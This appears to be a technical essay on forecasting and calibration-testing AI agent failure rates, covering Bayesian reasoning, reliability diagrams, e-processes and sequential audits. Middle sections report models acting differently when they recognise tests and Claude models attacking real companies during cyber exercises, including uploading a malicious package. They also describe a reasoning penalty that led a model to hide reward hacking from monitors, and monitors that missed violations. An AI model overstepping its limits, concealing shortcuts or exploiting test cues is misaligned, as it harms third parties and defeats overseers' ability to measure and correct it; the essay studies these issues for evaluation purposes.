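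The formula requires at least two sessions for each response that occurs, and it assumes sessions are independent. If sessions from the same user resemble each other, the company can subtract the square of the clustered standard error instead. If the company assigns responses at random with known probabilities, it can also divide each Brier score by the probability of the response that occurred. This is the same weighting that corrects for uneven reviews.

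### Keeping a record that allows fair scoring

Suppose the company publishes its forecasts of 8% and 1%, and switches the safeguard on for all but a random tenth of the month's sessions.

| Safeguard | Forecast | Sessions | Expected unauthorised changes | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 8% | 1,000 | 80 | 90 |
| On | 1% | 9,000 | 90 | 99 |

The overall rate is 1.9%, far below the warning of 8%, but the forecasts did well when each session is compared with the forecast for the response it received. The company expected 170 unauthorised changes and observed 189, a difference that chance could explain if sessions are independent. The penalty $\hat D$ is about 0.0000016. It would have been about 50 times higher if the forecaster had predicted 12% without the safeguard.

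To score forecasts this way, the company has to save them before anybody responds to them, along with the definition of the event and the rule that triggers the safeguard. If the forecaster revises the numbers during the month, the company uses each session to score the forecasts that were in force when the session began.

For every session, the log should record whether the safeguard was running, which may differ from what the policy required. It should also record the probability that the random draw would assign the safeguard, any other information that influenced the decision, and whether the user or the agent could see the forecast.

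The event must have the same definition with and without the safeguard, so if attempted deletions count, they must also count when the safeguard stops them. Reviewers should label outcomes without knowing the forecast, and where possible without knowing whether the safeguard was on.

Leaving the safeguard off in 1,000 sessions leads to about 70 extra unauthorised changes, which cost $14,000. It also avoids $8,000 in lost time, so the test costs a net $6,000 a month. If the possible failures are too costly for such a test, the company should mark its forecast for sessions without the safeguard as untested.

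## Systems that behave differently when tested

If something in an agent's context reveals that a session is a test, the agent can behave differently than it would in ordinary use. If it does, test results are poor evidence about ordinary use, however many there are.

### A million tests that change nothing

Suppose the company considers two hypotheses about its agent. Under the first, the agent never deletes a database without authorisation. Under the second, it never does so in a test but does so in 1% of real sessions. The company's prior odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the first. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by a ratio for each result $y_i$ in context $x_i$:

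$$\frac{P(H_1\mid \text{data})}{P(H_2\mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\times\prod_i \frac{P_1(y_i\mid x_i)}{P_2(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

A passed test has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so every ratio is 1. After a million passed tests the odds are still 99 to 1, and the forecast for real sessions is still 0.01 × 1%, or 0.01%. The 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 0.0003% for the same tests, over 30 times lower than that forecast.

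The same thing happens with any two hypotheses that agree on every context observed so far. The forecast for the remaining contexts then depends entirely on the prior. Reweighting an old log fails in a similar way when the agent gets a browser, but in that case the company knows that browser sessions are missing. With testing, the company's records may put a test and a real session in the same category even though the agent has a cue that distinguishes them.

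A cautious guardrail can still account for the second hypothesis. The credible set that Bengio and colleagues propose would keep this hypothesis if $\alpha$ is at most 0.01. The upper bound on deletions would then be 1% per real session, and more tests would not lower it.

To learn from tests, the forecaster has to assume that the system cannot tell the observed contexts from the target ones, or does not act on the difference. The assumption need not hold perfectly. Suppose the second hypothesis is true, but the agent mistakes one test in 100 for real use and acts as it would there. A million tests should then produce about 100 deletions, so a clean record would all but rule the hypothesis out. If the agent mistakes only one test in 10,000, a million tests should produce about one deletion. The chance of a clean record would then be 37%, so seeing one would raise the odds against the hypothesis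 only to about 270 to 1.

### How recognisable tests are

Williams and colleagues used a copy of GPT-5.2 to detect tests. They also searched the model's private reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test and for reasoning about the oversight process. The table compares real conversations, simulated deployment and traditional tests on all three measures.

| Source of the transcripts | Labelled as a test | Reasoning mentions being tested | Reasoning about oversight |
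|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA, a question-answering test | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The scheming tests check whether a model covertly pursues its own aims, and the reward-hacking tests give it chances to cheat, for example on impossible coding tasks. The detector relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it labelled as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

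These figures matter most for a system that behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose an agent oversteps in 2% of the sessions it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it recognised tests as well as the detector did, it would overstep in 1.89% of sessions in real use and 1.90% in simulated deployment, but in at most 0.02% in any of the traditional tests. A forecaster who relied on the traditional tests would underestimate the rate in real use by a factor of at least 85.

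The detector's results don't show that GPT-5.2 behaves differently when tested. The detector was asked a direct question, whereas a model working on a task may never consider whether it is being tested, and may behave the same if it does. Williams and colleagues also found that awareness of testing and reasoning about oversight seemed to affect the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployment. This is some evidence about behaviour, but it depends on a judgement of what the model wrote.

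The close match between simulated and real conversations has limits too. The detector was asked to spot tests, which is easier to fail at than comparing simulated and real chats directly. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own earlier conversations, whereas a new model would be continuing an older model's, and the change of style partway through could reveal the simulation.

Counting how often models write that they are being tested probably understates how often a cue affects their behaviour. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

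Coding agents also seem to suspect tests more often than chatbots do. In a November 2026 study of six models by OpenAI, which Exame also reports, the models wrote that they might be in a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real Codex sessions studied. If this suspicion makes an agent more careful, it already lowers the rate of misbehaviour measured in real use, and that rate could rise if later models become better at recognising real work.

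It is still disputed whether suspecting a test makes models more careful. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the AI commentator thezvi notes that awareness of testing is much higher in that Google model than before, and finds mixed evidence on how much it affects the results.

### Mistaking the real world for a test

A system can also make the opposite mistake. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Each was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

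In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as simulated, despite clear evidence that it was real. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model individual results from the incident, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to read those results as signs of a real system.

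An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was on a complete replica. It stopped its attack when it discovered the mistake, but in most of Anthropic's reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

Anthropic's reruns test the forecaster's assumption directly by changing the evidence in the context and measuring what the model does next. Given clearer signs that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when the context contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

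A model's statements about its surroundings are therefore a poor guide to what it would do if they changed. In July, Anthropic attributed the first three incidents to the models' belief that the targets were simulated, but it now says it relied too heavily on the models' own statements.

Forecasters can't dismiss harmful behaviour in a test just because the model thought nothing was at stake, since it may think the same when the stakes are real. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise whose only solution was out of bounds. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. In a separate replica of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. In a real environment, they might refrain from such actions, or they might call that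 environment simulated too and act the same way. Both hypotheses fit the results, so repeating the exercise wouldn't change their relative odds.

The incidents do not provide a rate for ordinary use either. They consist of seven runs, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Dividing seven by 481 million would give a meaningless forecast, because very few of those transcripts can have combined an order to attack, an open connection and a claim that everything was simulated. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack.

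The company can run the same kind of experiment on its agent, for example by giving it 1,000 tasks with the usual signs of a test, such as invented company names, and another 1,000 with those signs removed. If the agent oversteps in 10 of the first group and 30 of the second, the difference is 2 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.6, so the agent probably responds to the signs. Equal rates would suggest that it doesn't, but it could still respond to signs that the company didn't think to remove.

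### Penalising what a model writes

Several of these measurements depend on the model's written reasoning, and training can change what that reasoning reveals. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a good score without doing the task properly. The run was not part of any model that Google released.

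According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often related words appeared, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often throughout. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less often, although the evidence comes from a single pair of runs.

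A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and training rewards both. The reasoning was used to measure shortcuts, and the penalty reduced its sensitivity, in the sense used for graders. A monitor that caught every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning would have caught 88.8% of all shortcuts at the start of the run and 63.6% at the end.

Suppose the model takes 1,000 shortcuts in a fixed set of tasks before training and 1,260 after it, assuming that shortcuts rise by the same 26% as suspicious features. The monitor would catch 888 before training and about 801 after. A forecaster who corrected the second figure with the monitor's old sensitivity would estimate 801/0.888, or about 902, and report a 10% fall in shortcuts when they had risen by 26%. The record becomes less complete without anything being erased, unlike when an agent edits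 its log.

Google's stated policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. A company that follows this policy must still remeasure a monitor's sensitivity after each training run, using shortcuts found without the monitor. Tests in which cheating leaves hidden signs in the finished work can provide these shortcuts.

Even reasoning that nobody has trained against can mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that the monitors it uses to review transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Exame describes a simulation run by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records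 or explain the difference, and other researchers have found cases where the reasoning helps. The company could therefore run one monitor on the actions alone and another on the actions and reasoning, and review the sessions where their results differ.

### Does learning during deployment help?

In a more deliberate version of the problem, a system behaves well until misbehaving would benefit it. Researchers on AI alignment forums argued years ago about whether online learning, which keeps updating the system while it is in use, would help.

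One side argued that online learning changes little. When a system that learns online acts at step $t$, it has already trained on steps 1 to $t-1$, so each step is a new deployment of a trained system. If the action at step $t$ does irreparable damage, a correction at step $t+1$ comes too late. A forecast based on earlier steps also fails if the system could not have gained from misbehaving in any of them.

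The other side replied that the prospect of quick correction could deter a system from misbehaving, and that researchers should estimate the probability of harm instead of demanding a worst-case guarantee. The first side accepted that correction might deter a system, but doubted that this was an advantage. A deterred system may wait to misbehave, and people would then miss the warning that an early, repairable failure gives them.

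A related exchange concerned random checks during deployment. If a random draw decides which outputs to check, and the system cannot predict the draw, the checked outputs are representative of the rest. The company's random reviews work this way, especially if it makes the draw after each session ends. The critics answered that this is ordinary random sampling and fails if the behaviour depends on something that changes later. For example, a system could behave well until somebody publishes the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that has never been factored. Checks made before then would not show how the system behaves afterwards.

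Random checks also take a long time to catch misbehaviour that depends on rare opportunities. Suppose the agent can gain by misbehaving in one session in 100,000, and it takes every such chance. With 10,000 sessions a month, it misbehaves about once every ten months. If the company reviews 5% of sessions at random, it will review one of these sessions about every 17 years on average.

The recent incidents somewhat support the argument about warnings. Anthropic's models failed in ways that left time to respond, and the company has since added tests for such behaviour, tightened its monitoring and isolated its test environments better. But a warning helps only if somebody notices it. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had not included it.

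In Google's training run, feedback meant to reduce shortcuts made them harder to see. An online learner given the same penalty could stop showing warning signs while in use. Neither case shows a system holding back misbehaviour until it would benefit. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to evade oversight, and the system in Google's run may have stopped mentioning its shortcuts simply because the penalty favoured leaving them out.

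## Testing whether the forecasts were calibrated

Whatever method produced a forecast, the company can test it only against outcomes that had no influence on it. It also has to fix the test in advance, because a forecaster who already knows the outcomes can usually find a grader, period or grouping that makes the forecasts look good. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before anybody knows the outcomes, the company saves each forecast with its time of issue, the definition of the event and the sessions it covers.
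2. It freezes the labelling procedure, including the grader and its prompt.
3. It chooses the bins, the statistical test and a simple baseline, such as last month's rate.
4. When the outcomes arrive, it plots them against the forecasts, runs the test and compares the forecasts' score with the baseline's.

OpenAI did much of this for GPT-5.4. Before generating the main results of *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) registered the hypothesis that two AI agents fail together less often if their models come from different vendors. Using a different model did reduce joint failures, but also changing the vendor made no significant difference. Because they had registered the hypothesis, they could not quietly drop it when the results failed to support it.

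### Reliability diagrams and bins

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency of the event against the forecast probability. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Forecasters usually sort the forecasts into bins first, and the choice of bins can change the picture. Suppose the company has these results for 4,000 sessions:

| Forecast | Sessions | Expected failures | Observed failures |
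|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 18 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 12 |
| 4% | 1,000 | 40 | 56 |
| 6% | 1,000 | 60 | 44 |

With two bins split at 3%, the company expected 30 failures in the lower bin and 100 in the upper bin and observed exactly those numbers, so the forecasts look perfectly calibrated. With bin edges at 1.5% and 5%, the same forecasts look too extreme, because the lowest bin has 18 failures instead of the expected 10 and the highest has 44 instead of the expected 60.

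This happens with real forecasts too. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one summer's daily rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, and got drastically different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins. The problem also affects the numbers that summarise a diagram. When GPT-5.2 states its confidence in its answers, it mostly uses a few values such as 95 and 100. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) finds that its calibration error on one benchmark differs by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that changing the number of bins can even reverse the ranking of two predictors. (Smooth calibration error avoids bin edges altogether.)

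CORP, a method from Dimitriadis and colleagues, chooses the bins from the data, assuming only that the event is at least as likely when the forecast is higher. It starts with one bin per forecast value and merges neighbours wherever the observed frequency falls as the forecast rises. In the table, the event occurred 1.8% of the time for forecasts of 1% and 1.2% of the time for forecasts of 2%, so CORP merges the two bins and the diagram shows 1.5% for both. It also merges the bins for forecasts of 4% and 6%, where the frequencies were 5.6% and 4.4%, and the diagram shows 5% for both. The forecaster can evidently tell low risk from high, but the log does not provide evidence that it can tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk, or a 4% risk from a 6% risk.

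The diagram can also include bands showing how far the points would stray by chance if the forecasts were calibrated. These bands assume independent or at least exchangeable cases, so they are too narrow if sessions from the same user resemble each other.

Some forecasts give a whole distribution, for example for the number of files an agent will change. For each outcome, the company can record the probability that the forecast gave to a value no higher than the actual one. If the forecasts are calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Wide bins can average out an uneven pattern, while narrow ones contain too few outcomes to reveal it. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, derives the largest useful number of bins:

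$$N_{\max} = \frac{n^2\epsilon^4}{8\,[\Phi^{-1}(1-R/2)]^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of independent outcomes, $\epsilon$ is the smallest miscalibration worth detecting, $R$ is the acceptable sum of the false-alarm and miss probabilities, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 5,000 outcomes, $\epsilon = 0.127$ and $R = 10\%$, the limit is 303 bins. If those outcomes had the company's design effect of 3.4, using the effective sample size for $n$ would reduce the limit to about 26 bins.

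### Forecasts that take every past outcome into account

Suppose the company forecasts each session just before it starts, knowing how all the earlier ones ended. It gives 1% to each of 2,000 sessions and observes 32 failures instead of 20. The usual test divides the total error by its standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{\sum_i (y_i-p_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}} = \frac{32-20}{\sqrt{2{,}000\times0.01\times0.99}} \approx 2.7$$

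If the forecasts were right, a count this high would have a probability below 1%.

The test does not require independent outcomes. As in Dawid's proof, each residual $y_i - p_i$ averages zero given the past if the forecasts are right. The residual of an earlier session $i$ is already known when the forecaster issues the forecast for a later session $j$. The later residual averages zero whatever the earlier one was, so the two are uncorrelated. Their variances therefore add as they would for independent outcomes.

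A user whose last session failed may be more likely to have another failure, but a correct forecast for the next session already includes that higher risk. If the forecaster ignores the pattern and keeps forecasting 1%, the forecasts are wrong given the past, and a large $z$ is evidence of a real mistake.

Errors can still cancel in the total. If 5 of the first 1,000 sessions fail and 15 of the next 1,000, the total is exactly the expected 20 and $z$ is zero. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, found that inflation forecasts were miscalibrated mainly in certain periods, such as the surge after the pandemic, and that tests on the full sample often missed this. The company should therefore also plot the running total of residuals.

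### Forecasts made in one batch

The same test is misleading if the company makes all 2,000 forecasts on the first of the month. Suppose a model update that day is equally likely to produce a failure rate of 0.5% or 1.5%. Given what the company knows, 1% is the right forecast for every session. But all the sessions share the update, so the standard deviation of the failure count is 10.9 instead of 4.4, and 32 failures are only 1.1 standard deviations above the expected 20. A test at the 5% level that used 4.4 would reject these correct forecasts in about 65% of such months.

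Correlation between sessions from the same user has a milder effect. If the 2,000 sessions came from 80 users with 25 sessions each, and the correlation within each user's sessions was 0.1, $z$ would fall from 2.7 to 1.5. Standard errors clustered by user correct for this, but not for a cause that affects every user. For such causes, each month counts as a single observation, so the company needs many months of forecasts to test whether they were calibrated.

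The company can still test whether the forecaster identified the right sessions. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monitor for credit-risk models that takes the number of defaults in each month as given and tests only which loans defaulted. A shared cause that raises the odds of default equally for every loan does not affect this test. The company could likewise take the month's 32 failures as given and check whether they occurred mostly in the sessions with the highest forecasts.

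### Betting against the forecasts

The $z$ test assumes that the company decided in advance to test once, after 2,000 sessions. A team with a dashboard may test every day. If it runs a 5% test on each of 30 days, it will reject a correct forecaster at least once in more than a quarter of months. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that such repeated testing eventually raises a false alarm even if the model is perfectly stable.

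An e-process is a running measure of evidence that stays valid however often the team looks and whenever it stops. The team starts with an imaginary dollar and, before each session, bets against the forecast at odds that are fair if the forecast is right. For a forecast of $p_0$ and a betting fraction $\lambda$, the outcome $y$ multiplies the money by

$$1+\lambda(y-p_0)$$

If $p_0$ is right given the past, this factor averages 1, so the money is a martingale. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5%.

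Bhardwaj and colleagues note that if the team bets on a particular alternative rate $p_1$, the best fraction is $(p_1-p_0)/(p_0(1-p_0))$. The factor then equals the probability of the outcome under $p_1$ divided by its probability under $p_0$. In a bet on 2% against 1%, each failure doubles the money and each session without one multiplies it by 0.98/0.99. After 32 failures in 2,000 sessions, the team has

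$$2^{32}\times\Big(\frac{0.98}{0.99}\Big)^{1968} \approx 9$$

That is less than $20, so a team that looks daily cannot yet reject the forecasts, although a team that had planned a single look could. But the daily team can keep testing, and its earlier looks require no correction. If failures keep occurring at the same rate, its money will reach $20 after about 720 more sessions. It can then reject the forecasts, and the rejection stands even if the money later falls.

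The guarantee holds for any bet chosen before the outcome, but detecting an error takes longer with a bad bet. A bet on 1.6% would have reached about $22 here, but nobody could have known it was the best choice before seeing the data. Splitting the dollar equally between 1.6% and 2% would have given about $15. In tests of an e-process that certifies reliability, Bhardwaj and colleagues found false-certification rates of at most 4.71% for every bet they tried, but the average time to certification ranged from 15 to 404 tasks.

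A team can also use bets to estimate the rate. It runs a separate e-process for each possible rate and keeps the rates whose e-process has stayed below 20. The rates kept at each look form a range. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that these ranges are a confidence sequence, meaning that with probability at least 95% they contain the true rate at every look. If the team spreads its bets evenly over all rates, 32 failures in 2,000 sessions give a range of about 0.7% to 3.0%. The ordinary 95% interval, which is valid for a single planned look, is 1.1% to 2.2%.

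These bets are fair only if each forecast is correct given the earlier outcomes, not just correct on average. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example in which one fair coin toss decides every outcome, so all are 1 or all are 0. A forecast of 50% matches the marginal rate, which is the rate before any outcome is seen. But with $\lambda = 1$, eight ones in a row turn the dollar into $1.5^8$, or about $25.60. The test therefore rejects the forecast half the time instead of 5% of the time. After the first outcome, the correct forecast for the rest is 0% or 100%. Forecasts that the company made in one batch can't reflect that outcome, so an e-process is not a valid test of their marginal rates.

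The method also works for forecasts that give a range. If the company forecasts a failure rate between 4% and 9%, a bet that the rate is above 9% is fair at 9% and unfavourable at any lower rate. The choice of bets matters, as an example in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) shows. A model predicts that a simulated robot's moves succeed 75% of the time, but wind raises the rate to 95% for moves to the right and lowers it to 55% for moves to the left. If the robot moves equally often in both directions, its overall success rate is still 75%, so bets that ignore direction cannot detect the error.

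### Choosing test cases during the audit

Auditors often use early results to decide what to test next. The cases they choose are not a random sample, so the failure rate among them does not estimate the system's overall rate. But if each bet is fair given the past, the auditor may choose the next case in any way that does not depend on its outcome.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses betting to test two opposing hypotheses. The first is that the system meets a performance threshold in every group that makes up at least 5% of cases. At each step the auditor picks a group, draws a random case from it and bets that the system will do worse than the threshold. If the auditor's money reaches $20, the system fails the audit. The second hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group within a set number of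 tests. If the auditor can reject that hypothesis, the system passes this particular audit.

In their main experiment, they simulated an AI system that answers science questions and made some versions weak in chemistry. They ran each setting 100 times at the 5% level. None of the methods reported a failing group when there was none, though 100 runs without a false alarm are still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Auditors who knew where the weakness was could find it in 15 to 25 tests. Those who had to search for it needed more tests, but adaptive auditors found it much more often than those who followed a fixed plan.

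They also audited a system that extracts patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. Its overall agreement with human annotators was 88%, above the 83% threshold, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The best adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

A pass means little if the auditor is bad at finding weaknesses. In the simulations, auditors with a fixed plan frequently passed systems that had one. Zhou and colleagues also prove that, for any valid method, the rate of passes before the auditor has used the whole test budget cannot exceed the permitted error rate. A company that wants to show good performance therefore cannot stop testing after a short run of successes.

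Sequential tests can also monitor a single run of an agent. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier, a model that scores each step the agent takes. After each step, it estimates how many times more probable the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one, and it stops the run if this ratio crosses a threshold. To set the threshold, it records the highest ratio reached in each of a set of successful runs and chooses a value that few of those runs exceed.

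The tests covered six datasets and three agents. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%, the method stopped 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's scores directly stopped 84% of failing runs, but also 60% of successful ones. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, stopping runs early used 84% of the original tokens but reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%. Most of the alternatives needed more than 98% of the original tokens for similar accuracy.

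A false-alarm rate of 40% would be far too high for most companies. To lower it to 5% with the method's settings, a company needs at least 116 successful runs to set the threshold. These runs must be independent draws from the same distribution as later successful runs, so the company has to collect new ones after a model update.

### Outcomes that arrive late

A user may take weeks to notice that the agent deleted a file. If the company counts every session without a report as harmless, recent forecasts will look too high. The company can avoid this by defining the event as a deletion reported within, say, three weeks, and leaving each session out of the test until three weeks have passed.

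The delay also makes the simple e-process invalid. Suppose the company makes weekly forecasts and learns each outcome three weeks later. A new cause of failures can affect three weeks of outcomes before the company can account for it in a forecast. Each forecast may be right given what the company knew, but the errors are correlated, so the team cannot multiply the bets together.

Grob and colleagues use a solution from *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021). They split the weeks into three series: weeks 1, 4, 7 and so on; weeks 2, 5, 8 and so on; and weeks 3, 6, 9 and so on. Within each series, they know every earlier outcome before they place the next bet, so they can multiply the results of the bets. They then average the highest values that the three series have reached. For a delay of $h$ periods, this average must exceed the usual threshold multiplied by $e\ln h$,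 where $e \approx 2.718$. With a three-week delay, the threshold rises from 20 to about 60, and each series has only a third of the data.

While it waits, the company can monitor the inputs. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, simulated outcome delays of 30 to 180 days for about 590,000 payment transactions. Monitoring without outcomes always detected changes in the kinds of transactions, but never detected a change in which transactions were fraudulent when the inputs looked the same. Similarly, the company could notice a rise in database work, but not a new tendency to delete files during the same work.

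### How many rare events a test needs

A test's power is the probability that it detects a wrong forecast. For rare events, power depends mainly on the expected number of events. Suppose the company expects ten failures and rejects its forecast if it sees 16 or more, which happens about 5% of the time when the forecast is right. If the true rate is twice the forecast, the test will detect the error about 84% of the time.

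To expect ten failures, the company needs 1,000 sessions if the forecast is 1% and a million if it is one in 100,000. A million sessions would take it more than eight years. Dependence between sessions increases these numbers. By the 3/n rule, the company would need about 300,000 independent sessions without a failure to reject a forecast of one in 100,000 as too high.

A forecast that is far too low can fail sooner. If the company forecasts one deletion per million sessions but sees one in the first 10,000, that event had only about a 1% chance under the forecast.

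The company can test the forecaster sooner by pooling forecasts for different events. If the forecaster gives each of 50 kinds of failure a one in 100,000 chance per session, the company can expect ten failures in two months, or 20,000 sessions. The pooled test shows whether the forecasts for rare events are too low overall, but it may miss a large error for one kind of failure. The result can also be misleading if several kinds of failure share a cause.

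### Comparing two forecasters

A forecaster may pass every calibration test and still be no more useful than last month's rate. The company therefore scores the forecaster and this baseline on the same sessions. Let $d_i$ be the baseline's Brier score in session $i$ minus the forecaster's, so positive values favour the forecaster.

Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, note that the running total of each $d_i$ minus its expected value given the past is a martingale. They need no assumption that sessions are independent or that behaviour is stable, and neither forecaster has to be right. The older Diebold–Mariano test, by contrast, assumes stationarity and a sample size fixed in advance. Choe and Ramdas derive confidence sequences for the average difference, and an e-process against the hypothesis that the forecaster has been no better than the baseline on average.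 In its simplest form it is

$$E = \exp\Big(\lambda\sum_i d_i-\frac{-\ln(1-c\lambda)-c\lambda}{c^2}\sum_i d_i^2\Big)$$

where $c$ is at least twice the largest possible size of $d_i$, and the company fixes $\lambda$ between 0 and $1/c$ beforehand.

Suppose the forecaster gives each of the company's 8,000 bug fixes a 1% chance of failing and each of its 2,000 server and database sessions a 6% chance, while the baseline gives 2% to all of them. If 80 of the bug fixes and 120 of the other sessions fail, the differences sum to 4.0 and their squares to 0.76. With $c = 0.16$ and $\lambda = 3$, $E$ is more than 900. The threshold is 40 when the company tests for a difference in either direction, so one month of data is enough to show that the forecaster did better.

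Smaller differences take much longer to detect. Choe and Ramdas compared FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games. The betting odds predicted better on average, but the 95% confidence sequence for the difference excluded zero only after about 10,000 games.

The hypothesis has to be about average performance. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) tests the stronger hypothesis that one forecaster is never better than the other. Choe and Ramdas give the example of a forecaster who is slightly better every Sunday and much worse on all other days. A powerful test would correctly reject the stronger hypothesis, but a company that chose the forecaster for this reason would get worse forecasts on most days.

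The result also covers only the sessions that the company scored. If the baseline was 1%, the forecaster predicted 1.5%, and an update happened to raise that month's rate to 1.5%, the forecaster would beat the baseline that month even if it had no way of predicting the update. The comparison would not show whether it will do better after the next update.
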